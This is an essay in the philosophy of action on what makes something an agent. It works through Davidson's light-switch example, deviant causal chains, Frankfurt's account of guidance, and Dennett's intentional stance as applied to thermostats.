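# What Makes Something an Agent: Goals, Knowledge and Selective Action in People, Groups and Machines

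## Three requirements for being an agent

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. The standard examples are adult human beings, who open doors, cross streets and sign contracts. Philosophers disagree about whether dogs, bacteria, companies, states and computer programs are also agents. This disagreement has practical consequences. For example, whether anyone can blame a company for a fraud depends in part on whether the company did anything. Most work on the question belongs to the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what people do and what happens to them, and to social ontology, which studies what groups and institutions are.

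### Acting and merely causing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad use of the word on which agency is nearly everywhere, since any two things in causal contact change each other. When acid dissolves metal, for example, the acid is the agent and the metal is the "patient" that undergoes the change. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean the performance of intentional actions, such as a person opening a door.

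It is hard to say what the narrower sense adds. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, Ferrero points out that defining agency as the capacity to act explains hardly anything, while defining it as the capacity to cause change includes far too much. The sun would be an agent when it burns someone's skin, and so would vinegar when it curdles milk. Ferrero therefore offers no definition and starts from an intuitive contrast between doings and mere happenings. If a gust of wind knocks you over, your fall is something that happens to you, but getting back up is something you do. People rely on this contrast all the time. It would be a mistake to dodge a chasing dog as if it were a ball in flight, because the dog will turn when you turn, whereas the ball will keep to its path.

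There are also grades of activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* begins with a fire burning a log, then moves to ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird, and ends with people making phone calls and knitting sweaters. The ants and the cat act in a sense that the fire does not, and a tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle sets the human cases apart from the animal ones. Most of the hard questions about agency concern things that fall between the fire and the human cases.

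Agency is a capacity, and a being can have a capacity without using it. If a spasm moves my arm, I am not the agent of that movement, but I am still an agent, just as I am when asleep.

### A working test

Definitions of agency vary widely. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) collects proposals based on pursuing goals, having a sense of owning one's decisions, being independent, and being able to model oneself or one's surroundings. Because of this variety, the three requirements below are best treated as a working test that a hard case might give us reason to revise. An agent must have a practical orientation, have some cognitive capacity, and act selectively.

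Something has a practical orientation if it is directed at bringing about or maintaining some state of affairs. A woman hunting for her keys tries her coat, then the kitchen table, then the car, and stops once she has them. Ferrero likewise mentions that an agent with a goal adjusts when something gets in the way, persists for a while, and stops when it succeeds. Acid has no such orientation. It eats at metal until one or the other runs out, and no result would count as failure. A marble in a bowl is harder to classify, because it returns to the bottom when pushed up the side, as if it were trying to get there. Ferrero notes that we might want to exclude physical systems that merely settle into an equilibrium, but leaves open how to do so. Perhaps the pattern of outward behaviour is enough to tell them apart from things with goals, or perhaps a thing with a goal must also contain a representation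 of it, an internal state that stands for how things are or should be.

Cognitive capacity is the ability to gather, hold and use information about one's situation and options. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) gives the example of someone who checks the weather forecast and whether the bus is on time to decide between walking to campus and taking the bus. A wind-up alarm clock lacks this capacity. It has a kind of practical orientation, derived from the purpose its maker gave it, but it rings at the set time even in an empty house because it can't detect whether anyone is there to wake.

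An act is selective when an agent does it instead of an available alternative because of its goals and information. The commuter takes the bus instead of walking because rain is likely and she wants to keep her books dry. A sunflower lacks this selectivity, and Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, uses it to show that pursuing a purpose is not enough for agency. It reliably moves to keep facing the sun, but it would be implausible to call it an agent. According to Pettit, it lacks the flexibility of an agent, which keeps pursuing its purpose through larger changes in circumstance than the angle of the sun and varies its behaviour to suit them. Pettit adds that a system can adjust in this way only if it registers the particulars of its situation, so selection depends on cognitive capacity. But a system can gather and store information about its surroundings without selecting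 anything, as a weather station does.

How much should selection involve? In its demanding form, reasoned selection, the agent weighs considerations for and against its options. Adlam and colleagues build their own test around something close to this. Their agent must be able to construct a model of its world, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

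E(action) = Σ p(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome, given the action)

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8, and the commuter values getting wet at −10 and the exercise from walking at +5. Walking is then worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it stays dry, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. She should take the bus if its expected utility is higher than −3.

Adlam and colleagues concede that people rarely do such calculations and sometimes fail to take the best option. They treat the formula as an idealisation and require the ability to choose well, not a perfect record. They set the standard this high because they want to know whether a purely quantum system could have the kind of agency that people show in everyday deliberation, and they do not claim that theirs is the only legitimate concept. For an inquiry that includes bacteria and wasps, that standard would prejudge too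 much. The working test requires only that there was an alternative, and that the agent's goals and information made the difference to which option it took.

The usual reason for requiring information and selection as well as a goal is that a goal alone cannot explain why an agent did one thing rather than another. Suppose a thirsty man reaches to his left for a glass of water. His thirst alone does not explain why he reaches left rather than right, but his thirst together with his belief that the glass is on his left does. If his arm would have moved left whatever he wanted or believed, his thirst would not explain the movement, even though he might still be thirsty.

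### The definition of List and Pettit

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed a similar definition in their book *Group Agency* (2011), and a good deal of later writing about companies and machines starts from it. According to Pauer-Studer's summary in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they set three conditions for being an agent, each necessary and together sufficient. An agent must have representational states, such as beliefs, motivational states, such as desires or preferences, and a capacity to process these states and act on them. The definition is functional, meaning that it specifies what the states do but not what they are made of. In List's example from *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, I go to the kitchen because I believe there is tea there and want to drink some.

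Motivational states match practical orientation, representational states match cognitive capacity, and the capacity to act on both matches selective acts. These matches are close but not exact. List and Pettit require a state inside the agent that encodes the goal, whereas practical orientation requires only that the entity be directed at some outcome, by whatever means. They also don't mention alternatives in their definition, though it nearly implies them, since something that acts in line with its beliefs would often have acted differently if it had believed something different.

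Pauer-Studer objects that this account captures only the mechanics of agency, because an agent must also reflect on whether it has a reason to act on a given desire. List and Pettit introduce critical reflection later in their book, but Pauer-Studer complains that they add it to the functional model without explaining how the two fit together. A robot might satisfy the functional definition, but Pauer-Studer denies that it would be an agent in the full sense, because we could credit it with beliefs and desires only metaphorically.

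The objection is a good one against anyone who offers the functional definition as a complete account of human agency. As an account of agency in general, the reflective requirement has a serious drawback, since it would exclude not only the robot but also a dog chasing a ball, which presumably does not reflect on its reasons. Pacherie (2026) raises a related worry about method in *Agency*. Philosophers have tended to model agency on human intentional action, as Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson did in the work that shaped the modern field, which makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. That is a reason to begin with the weaker notion of selection and ask, case by case, what reflection would add.

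### Four statuses

Arguments about companies and machines often slide between four statuses that are worth keeping apart.

An agent, in the broadest sense, is an entity that can act. An intentional agent acts on states that function as beliefs and goals. List presents the three conditions as requirements for intentional agency, which leaves room for simpler agents, though whether any exist is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the view that some organisms are capable of genuine agency without mental representations. It also notes Kim Sterelny's argument that a drive, understood as a basic mechanism without representational content, sometimes explains an animal's behaviour as well as a desire would.

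A moral agent is an intentional agent that can also understand moral requirements and respond to them. Dogs are the standard example of intentional agents that are not moral agents. Ferrero observes that a dog that chases you might have its reasons, but you can't ask it for a justification. A moral agent is not responsible for everything it does. List argues that responsibility also requires knowledge and control, so someone whose captors have kept the relevant facts from her is not fully responsible for a choice she makes without knowing them.

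A legal person is an entity to which the law assigns rights and duties. Companies are a familiar non-human example, since they can own property, make contracts and sue people. List distinguishes legal personhood from moral personhood. It is also distinct from agency, since a newborn can inherit a house long before she can make decisions about it. Ferrero holds the stricter view that full-blooded agency, the reflective and reason-giving kind found in adult humans, is a precondition for both legal and moral personhood. This is plausible enough for duties that the bearer must carry out herself, but much less so for rights, which a guardian can exercise on a child's behalf.

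We also cannot infer that an entity has the relevant capacities just because that would be convenient. List considers a hurricane that causes huge damage for which humans bear little responsibility. We might want somebody to blame, but the hurricane still bears no responsibility. Similarly, a court fining a company shows that the law treats the company as a person, but whether the company acted still has to be argued.

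### What agency is and how to detect it

One popular test for agency is whether we can predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, a strategy that Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. For Dennett, being an intentional agent consists in passing this test. For List, it consists in meeting the three conditions, and passing the test is good evidence that something meets them, in roughly the way that a high temperature is good evidence of an infection.

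Behaviour can be misleading evidence of agency. People readily attribute desires and intentions to animated objects on a screen, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to work by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in 1944. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* goes further and calls it circular to infer agency from outward behaviour alone. Doing so makes behaviour the de facto marker of agency, and we then class systems together because they perform alike, even if their internal processes are quite different.

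The charge of circularity is somewhat hasty. Scientists often infer hidden causes from visible effects, and the inference isn't circular as long as something could overturn it, such as a look at the mechanism or a trial under changed conditions. The charge does apply to those who infer agency from a stretch of behaviour and then refuse to let anything else count against it. Dennett would presumably reject the charge altogether, since on his view, if treating something as an agent predicts its behaviour well, there is no further fact about its agency to get wrong.

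The first case is a person turning on a light, where all three requirements are clearly met and the dispute is over how they combine to make an action. Thermostats, robots, bacteria, wasps and rats come next, because they let us ask how little information and selection an agent needs. Crowds, committees, companies and states follow. The people in them know things, want things and make choices, but it is hard to say when any of this can be attributed to the group. The game-playing program and the language model come last, because a machine's behaviour can look thoroughly selective while observers still disagree about which goal it is pursuing, or whether it has one.

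## A person turning on a light

A woman comes home in the evening, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, she also alerts a prowler that somebody is home. Donald Davidson introduced this example in 1963, with himself at the switch, and philosophers of action have argued over it ever since. The woman meets all three requirements of the working test. She wants the room lit, she knows where the switch is and what it does, and she flips it instead of leaving it alone because of what she wants and knows. She is clearly acting, but it is hard to say what her acting consists in.

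### One event, several descriptions

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, which reprints the 1963 essay with its successors, Davidson (2001) counts everything she did as one action under four descriptions. This seems to lead to a contradiction. She flipped the switch intentionally, but she did not alert the prowler intentionally. If the flipping and the alerting are the same event, then that event was both intentional and not intentional.

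Davidson's answer is that an event is intentional only under a description. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though the man is Polonius and there is only one killing. Knowledge also depends on description. I can know that the 8.15 bus is late without knowing that my sister's bus is late, even if my sister is on the 8.15.

For Davidson, a person is the agent of an event if what she did is intentional under at least one description, and she is then its agent however we describe it. So the woman did alert the prowler, though not intentionally. In another of Davidson's examples, if I spill coffee on purpose, I am the agent. If I mean to empty out a cup of tea but it holds coffee, spilling the coffee is still my action, because I intentionally emptied the cup. If you jog my hand and the coffee spills, I am not the agent. Similarly,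 an officer who presses a button meaning to call for tea, and so fires the torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, has sunk the ship, but an officer whom a wave throws against the same button has not.

Davidson argues that there is only one action here, using the example of a queen who kills the king by pouring poison in his ear. If the killing were a further action that her hand movement caused, she would have caused herself to kill the king, which is absurd. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, even though the poison has yet to take effect. On Davidson's view, all we ever do is move our bodies, and the rest happens without further action from us. When we say that she killed the king, we describe her movement by one of its effects, the king's death.

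The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this way of counting actions with Alvin Goldman's, on which flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are two actions and the first "generates" the second. The disagreement hardly matters for the question of agency, since on both views the woman alerts the prowler only because there is something else she does intentionally.

Davidson took the idea of one action under many descriptions from Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* appeared in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* retells her example of a man who moves his arm up and down, thereby working a pump, thereby sending water to a house, thereby poisoning the people inside. If we keep asking him "Why?", he can answer that he is pumping to get water to the house, and that he is doing that to kill the people inside. The question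 applies only to what he knows he is doing. If we ask the woman why she is alerting the prowler, she can only say that she didn't know she was.

Anscombe therefore makes the agent's knowledge of what she is doing a condition of intentional action. Davidson offers the counterexample of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. The man may not know whether he is succeeding, but if the tenth copy comes out, he has made it intentionally. The example is convincing, but the disagreement is narrow, because Davidson agrees that the man must know what he is doing under some description, and the man does know that he is writing.

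Davidson's criterion fits the woman at the switch very well, but some actions may fall outside it. In *Agents and Their Actions* (1998), Maria Alvarez and John Hyman argue that some human actions are not intentional under any description. Drumming one's fingers while waiting for a train may be an example. One could insist that the drummer wants to drum and has no further reason, but this description sounds invented to save the theory.

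### Reasons as causes

A person flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light. Davidson calls the full explanation her primary reason, which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For him, favourable attitudes include moral principles, economic prejudices and passing whims. A man might even have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

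From the attitude and the belief we can construct a practical syllogism, a form of argument that goes back to Aristotle:

1. Turning on the light is desirable.
2. Flipping this switch will turn on the light.
3. So flipping this switch is desirable.

Nobody needs to recite this syllogism while reaching for the switch. It shows what counted in favor of the action from the woman's point of view. It also explains why she alerted the prowler unintentionally, since her wants and beliefs had nothing to do with prowlers.

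The conclusion as stated is too strong. If a baby is asleep in the room, a second syllogism, starting from the premise that letting the baby sleep is desirable, would lead to the conclusion that she should leave the switch alone. The original premises support only the weaker conclusion that flipping the switch is desirable in so far as it turns on the light. Davidson came to reject his early view that the premises entail the stronger conclusion, because it left no room for a coherent account of moral conflict or weakness of will. He also denied that the syllogism could model how people weigh competing reasons. It gives one consideration in favour of what she did, which may be enough for a selective act but not for reasoned selection.

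A person can have a reason that fits an action, perform the action, and still not have acted for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went only for the haircut. According to Davidson, this is true because the desire for a haircut, together with the matching belief, caused him to go, and the desire for cream soda did not.

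When Davidson proposed this, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden argued that we explain why a driver raised his arm by redescribing the movement as signalling. He held that wanting to signal cannot cause signalling, because a cause must be logically independent of its effect and the desire is not logically independent of the action. But Melden confused events with our descriptions of them. For example, a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun's rays and the burn are still distinct.

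Another objection is that causes require laws, and there is no strict law that people who want light flip switches. Davidson replies that we can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that would predict which blows break which windows. He thinks some law must cover the case, but it need not be stated in terms of rocks and windows, or wants and switches.

Opponents of the causal theory still have to explain the difference between Larry's two reasons. Some appeal to what would have happened in other circumstances. Perhaps Larry would have gone to Gus even if the shop had run out of cream soda, but not if Gus had stopped cutting hair. This correctly implies that Larry went for the haircut. But what makes such a claim about Larry true? The obvious answer is that his desire for a haircut moved him to go.

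According to the simplest form of the causal theory of action, an event is an intentional action if beliefs and desires that make sense of it also cause it. Many later versions add an intention between the desire and the movement, since someone can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist will provide them, but stay at home until she intends to go. Davidson later accepted that intentions are more than beliefs and desires.

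### The climber who lets go

Davidson also supplied the best-known counterexample. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. He never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

The climber's case meets every condition of the simple theory. He has a desire and a belief that make sense of loosening his hold, and they cause his hold to loosen. We could write the same practical syllogism for him as for a cold-blooded killer. The difference between the two must therefore lie in how their beliefs and desires caused the hold to loosen, since both have the same beliefs and desires, with the same effect.

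Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. In the climber's case, the chain goes wrong inside the agent, before there is any action. It can also go wrong outside the agent. Davidson borrows an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses badly, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired the gun intentionally, but it is doubtful that he killed his enemy intentionally, although he wanted the death and brought it about.

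Davidson responded that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", but added that he despaired of spelling out what the right way was. This looks like cheating, because if the right way is just the way attitudes cause intentional actions, the definition uses the notion it was meant to define.

The account therefore fails as a definition, but this does not show that reasons are not causes. If the sun's rays pass through a glass bowl and set fire to a curtain, and the curtain burns my hand, the sun has caused my burn. I do not have a sunburn, because a sunburn has to come from the sun in the right way, but sunburns are still caused by the sun. Davidson himself says that his account does not define acting with an intention, only that it lets us understand such action without adding mysterious acts of will to the world. But a doctor can explain how sunlight damages skin, and Davidson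 has no comparable explanation to offer about the climber. Without one, the theory gives little help in deciding whether something is an agent when that is in doubt.

Alfred Mele proposes that the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing in between. This rules out the climber's case, because his nervousness comes between his thought and his slackening hands. Mele and Paul Moser also require that events follow the agent's plan, which rules out the gunman's case because his plan did not involve the pigs.

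Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that a plan can never be detailed enough. The gunman might plan for the bullet to strike his victim in the chest. It does, but she is wearing a bullet-proof vest, and the impact knocks her onto a knife, which kills her. We can add a condition about knives to the plan, but other accidents will always be possible, and we will soon be crediting the gunman with a plan more detailed than anyone has. Even a perfect match between plan and outcome may not be enough. Di Nucci imagines an invisible superhero who grabs a stray bullet in mid-flight and steers it exactly where the gunman meant it to go. He denies that the gunman killed anybody in this case, even though everything happened as planned.

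Markus Schlosser suggests instead that an intention must cause the movement because of its content, meaning what it is an intention to do. The climber's nervousness has no such content, so the movement it causes doesn't meet this condition. Di Nucci replies that content matters in this case too. The climber grew nervous precisely because he thought of dropping his companion, and the thought of a drink after the climb would not have loosened his grip.

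That is true, but Schlosser was partly right. Suppose the climber had been thinking of cutting the rope with a knife. The thought would have unnerved him just as much, and his hands would have slackened just the same, even though his plan did not involve slackening them. The content of his thought explains why he was nervous, but it does not shape the movement to suit the goal. This idea underlies another group of proposals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith, requiring that the movement be sensitive to what the goal demands. A killer would shake the rope loose if it stuck to his glove and undo a safety latch if he noticed one, but the unnerved climber would do neither.

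This seems to be the most promising repair. It changes the subject somewhat, because we are now also asking what the agent would do during the movement, as well as what started it.

### Guidance

Harry Frankfurt thought that to tell whether a movement is an action, we should ask from the start whether the person is guiding it as it occurs. In *The problem of action* (1988), first published in 1978, he grants that actions have causes, as other events do, but denies that any particular kind of causal history makes them actions.

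Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when its course can be adjusted to make up for interference. He counts purposive movement as action only when the agent guides it. As the woman crossed the dark room, her pupils widened to let in more light. Carafa describes how Frankfurt uses this reflex as an example of purposive movement that is guided by some mechanism in the woman, but not by the woman herself.

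A person can guide a movement without doing anything to it. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready to step in if necessary and could do so more or less effectively. The woman guides her reach for the switch in the same way. If her hand met the door frame, she would move it along until she found the switch. The climber was not ready to step in to keep his hands opening, and if anything would have tightened them if he could.

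Mele thinks guidance does need beliefs and desires as causes. He argues that the driver can be satisfied with the car's progress only if he has some desire or intention about it, and that it is natural to say he coasts because he wants to. Di Nucci replies that Mele needed to show that we must credit the driver with an intention to coast, but showed only that we may. Perhaps the driver intends only to get home, and coasting happens not to prevent that.

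Di Nucci is right about the intention to coast, but the reply still leaves the driver with an intention to get home. He seems to need something of the sort, because to be ready to correct the car's course he must have some idea of where it ought to be going. So guidance seems to need a goal, even if it does not need a separate intention for every part of an action. A causal theorist can accept this and say, with Kieran Setiya, that when someone acts intentionally, a desire both starts the movement and continues to guide it. On this reading, Frankfurt has told us a good deal about what "in the right way" means.

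Frankfurt's account is also incomplete. The pupil and the hand both adjust to circumstances, but he says that the agent guides only the hand. He still needs to explain what makes guidance the agent's rather than the work of some mechanism inside her. If we answer that it is hers when she is acting, we still haven't explained what acting is, which was also Davidson's problem.

Reflecting on what she does cannot be what makes turning on the light her action. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Frankfurt's remark that many creatures besides people can be active or passive with respect to their own movements. A spider moves its legs when it walks across a table, but not when a child pulls them with a string. If the contrast is the same for spiders as for us, it cannot rest on abilities that spiders lack, such as reflection. The case of the bacterium bears on whether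 the contrast requires any representation at all.

### Does the causal theory leave the agent out?

Unlike spiders, presumably, people care about their own motives. Frankfurt argued in a 1971 essay that this sets persons apart from other agents. Persons have second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have and act on. Suppose the woman flips the switch because of a compulsion to check the lights five times before bed. She wants to flip it, believes she is flipping it, and moves her hand with perfect control, but she hates the compulsion and wishes it did not move her. In Frankfurt's terms, she does not identify with the desire she acts on.

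David Velleman went further in 1992, arguing that if a person can always disown the attitudes that cause her to act, then those attitudes working together do not amount to *her* doing anything. In the causal theory, a desire and a belief produce an intention, the intention produces a movement, and the agent seems to be merely the place where this happens. Velleman thinks the theory at best captures defective actions and misses human action "par excellence". To repair it, he proposes that the desire to act in accordance with reasons can play the agent's part, because she cannot disown that desire.

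Michael Bratman agrees that something is missing but does not think it has to be a motive the person cannot disown. He appeals to policies about how to treat one's own desires. The woman might have a policy of giving her urge to check the lights no weight when she decides what to do. Bratman thinks such policies have the authority to represent her because they help keep her life coherent over time and settle which desires she will count as giving her reasons. A desire about a desire, by contrast, may seem to be just one more desire, with no obvious claim to represent the whole person. Gary Watson raised a similar objection to Frankfurt in 1975.

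Mele's reply to Velleman is simple and, I think, deflating. No desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. The human agent is just the human being who acts. Mele adds that someone who takes part in an action badly still takes part in it. The causal theory was meant to explain what it is to act intentionally, so it is no objection that it doesn't explain what it is to act wholeheartedly or autonomously.

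The compulsive light-checker shows why Mele is right about this. She wishes she didn't keep turning on the hall light, but she still acts when she does it. By contrast, a climber who let go out of nerves wouldn't say that he had released the rope against his better judgement. He didn't act, because he lacked control, not because he failed to endorse letting go. Second-order desires and policies are a good place to look for self-government in human beings, but requiring them of every agent would exclude small children and very probably all other animals.

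### Could she have done otherwise?

The working test requires that there was an alternative. It is tempting to read this as requiring that the agent could have done otherwise.

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, argued against a similar idea about blame, the principle that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. He described situations in which something makes it impossible for a person to do anything else, but plays no part in bringing about what she does. To apply this to the light switch, suppose a scientist has secretly put a device in the woman's brain that will send her hand to the switch if she shows any sign of leaving the light off. She flips the switch because she wants to see, and the device stays idle. The light was bound to go on, but she still seems to have turned it on as freely as anyone does.

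Davidson thinks that something still depends on the person in this case. If the device had moved her hand, she would not have flipped the switch intentionally. So it was up to her whether she acted, even though her hand would have moved either way.

This works for the device but not for every such case. Greenspan recounts a later example of Frankfurt's, in which a man decides to take a drug for its pleasant effects, unaware that he is addicted and that his addiction would have made him take it anyway. An addict who gives in to a craving takes the drug intentionally, since he wants it and knows what he is doing. The backup cause, his addiction, would therefore also have produced an intentional action, differing only in its motive.

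Helen Steward disagrees with Frankfurt. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that to act is to settle something that was open until then. Before the woman moves, it is not fixed whether she will flip the switch, and she settles this by flipping it. An agent therefore has a two-way power, to act or to refrain. If the distant past and the laws of nature had already fixed everything she would do, she would have nothing left to settle and so would not be acting. Steward applies this to many other animals as well as to people.

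Frankfurt and Steward disagree less about the brain device than they seem to. Steward can say, much as Davidson does, that the woman could have refrained from acting, even if her hand would then have moved anyway. Frankfurt's view of action may also count against his example. Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's 1969 counterexample is incompatible with his 1978 account of action as guidance. On that account, the coasting driver guides his car because he could turn the wheel if he needed to. If a hidden lock would have stopped him from turning it, he could not have intervened, and it is no longer clear that he was guiding the car.

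The main disagreement is over determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If Steward is right and determinism is true, nobody has ever turned on a light. That makes a great deal depend on a question in physics, yet the difference between flipping a switch and falling against it does not seem to depend on the answer. The woman's movement responds to her wants and beliefs when she flips the switch, but not when she falls against it.

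Selection therefore requires only something weaker than openness. Without the device, the woman would have left the switch alone if she had wanted darkness or thought the bulb was broken. Her goals and information made the difference between two options, as the working test requires, and an idle device elsewhere in her brain does not change that. Steward could reply that we are more certain that we act than that determinism is true, so if the two conflict, we should reject determinism. That may be right, but we would then be inferring that the future was open from our knowledge that we are agents, so openness could not help us find out whether anything else is an agent.

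## A thermostat and a tidying robot

A woman who turns on a light has far more than she needs to count as an agent. A thermostat is a good test of how much we could take away, because it has little more than a setting, a sensor and a switch.

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. An old-fashioned one contains a strip made of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the air cools. When it bends far enough, it closes a circuit and the furnace comes on. As the room warms, the strip straightens and opens the circuit, which turns the furnace off. This is a feedback loop because the thermostat changes the temperature, which then determines what the thermostat does next.

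The thermostat seems to meet all three requirements. It is directed at keeping the room near 68 degrees, the bend in the strip carries information about the room's temperature, and the setting and the temperature cause the furnace to come on rather than stay off. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* describes how the philosopher Fred Dretske used the thermostat to illustrate the two factors behind behaviour. The way the strip registers the temperature corresponds to a belief, and the set temperature to a desire. Yet hardly anyone would say that a thermostat acts, so either the working test is too weak or some agents are very simple.

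### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett was happy to count the thermostat as an agent. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) starts from three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if the clock stops working as designed, for example because somebody has pumped it full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics.

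From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, based on its situation and experience, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes. This is how we predict a chess opponent's moves. There may be dozens of legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, so we can ignore the rest without knowing anything about the opponent's brain or, if it is a computer, its circuits.

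The strategy works on people, most mammals, and even clams. It also works on the thermostat, which will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. For Dennett, being a believer just is being reliably predictable in this way, so he does not separate real believers from things we merely treat as believers.

This seems to let far too many things count as believers, and so as agents. Dennett raises the objection himself, with the example of the lectern he is speaking from. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and then correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that the lectern doesn't count as a believer, because we gain nothing from this prediction. We already knew the lectern would stay put, and made up a belief and a desire to fit.

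But an engineer who understands thermostats gains nothing from the intentional stance either, so the thermostat might be a believer for a baffled householder but not for the engineer. Robert Nozick raised the same problem about people. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything we do from the movements of particles. They would need the intentional stance for us no more than the engineer needs it for the thermostat, so it seems we would not be believers from their point of view.

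Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. If the Martians can't see what these movements have in common, they have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anybody looks for it. A human who overhears a woman on the telephone, telling her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with the boss, can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian could predict this only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behavior is an objective fact.

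This is a good answer to the charge that whether something has beliefs depends on who is looking. It is a much weaker reason to credit a thermostat with beliefs. The Martians might miss a pattern in thermostats, which can contain metal strips, mercury or microchips but all keep rooms near a set temperature. But Dennett points out that there are also indefinitely many ways of being a spark plug, and nobody credits spark plugs with beliefs. The design stance is enough to capture that sort of pattern.

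Dennett first allows the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then says that even this is too generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If we connected the same control mechanism to a different sensor and output, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So we should say only that it can believe that *something* is too much one way or the other.

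Suppose we improve the thermostat. We give it an eye that can spot shivering occupants, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. We let it choose its fuel, find the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to transfer to any other job, and makes it more natural to say that its states are about the warmth of this particular room. Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which real representation begins. That may well be true, but baldness has no exact starting point either, and some men are plainly not bald. The lack of a sharp boundary therefore doesn't oblige us to say that the simplest thermostat represents anything.

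### One mechanism or many

Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, gives a reason for leaving the thermostat out. He agrees that we can learn something by treating a thermostat as if it wanted a warm room, and he thinks it is a better illustration than Ned Block's vending machine. That machine gives you a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another, and Block compared the second state to a desire for a nickel. But the machine never does anything because it "thinks" that this will bring it a nickel, while the thermostat at least acts in ways that would bring about what it "wants".

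A single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, without treating 68 degrees as a goal. Its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. The switch doesn't change at 68 degrees, where the furnace will be on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down.

Bennett therefore proposes a unity condition, under which we are entitled to explain a set of behaviours by a goal and beliefs only if no single mechanical generalisation covers the same set. For example, an animal might get food by running, digging, climbing or keeping still, prompted by many different sights, smells and sounds. Each time, the animal had evidence that a certain movement would get it food, and made that movement. If we described these episodes only in terms of stimuli and muscles, we would miss what they have in common.

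Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its claim to have beliefs when we discovered how it worked. Bennett replies that the claim depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether we know about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still catch them intentionally. Bennett answers that this depends on what triggers the creature's movement. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, we are little tempted to say that the creature is pursuing a goal. If it makes the same movement in response to a wide variety of clues, it may well be pursuing one, but then it also meets Bennett's condition.

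Bennett uses "single" for a generalisation from one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, allowing for a few adjustable settings. The laws of physics don't count as such a generalisation, though they presumably cover everything an animal does. A generalisation of this kind covers the thermostat's behaviour but not a hunting fox's. Bennett accepts that in many cases between these two, talk of beliefs and goals is permissible but not very good.

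### Whose purposes?

Dretske had a different objection, which would apply even to a much more complicated thermostat. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007) quotes Dretske's requirement that in an agent "The thinking must explain the doing." Dretske thinks a state in an agent must cause a movement because of what the state means, not just have a meaning and also cause a movement. If I shout "Stop!" on a snowy slope and start an avalanche, my shout has a meaning and causes the avalanche, but any equally loud noise would have had the same effect.

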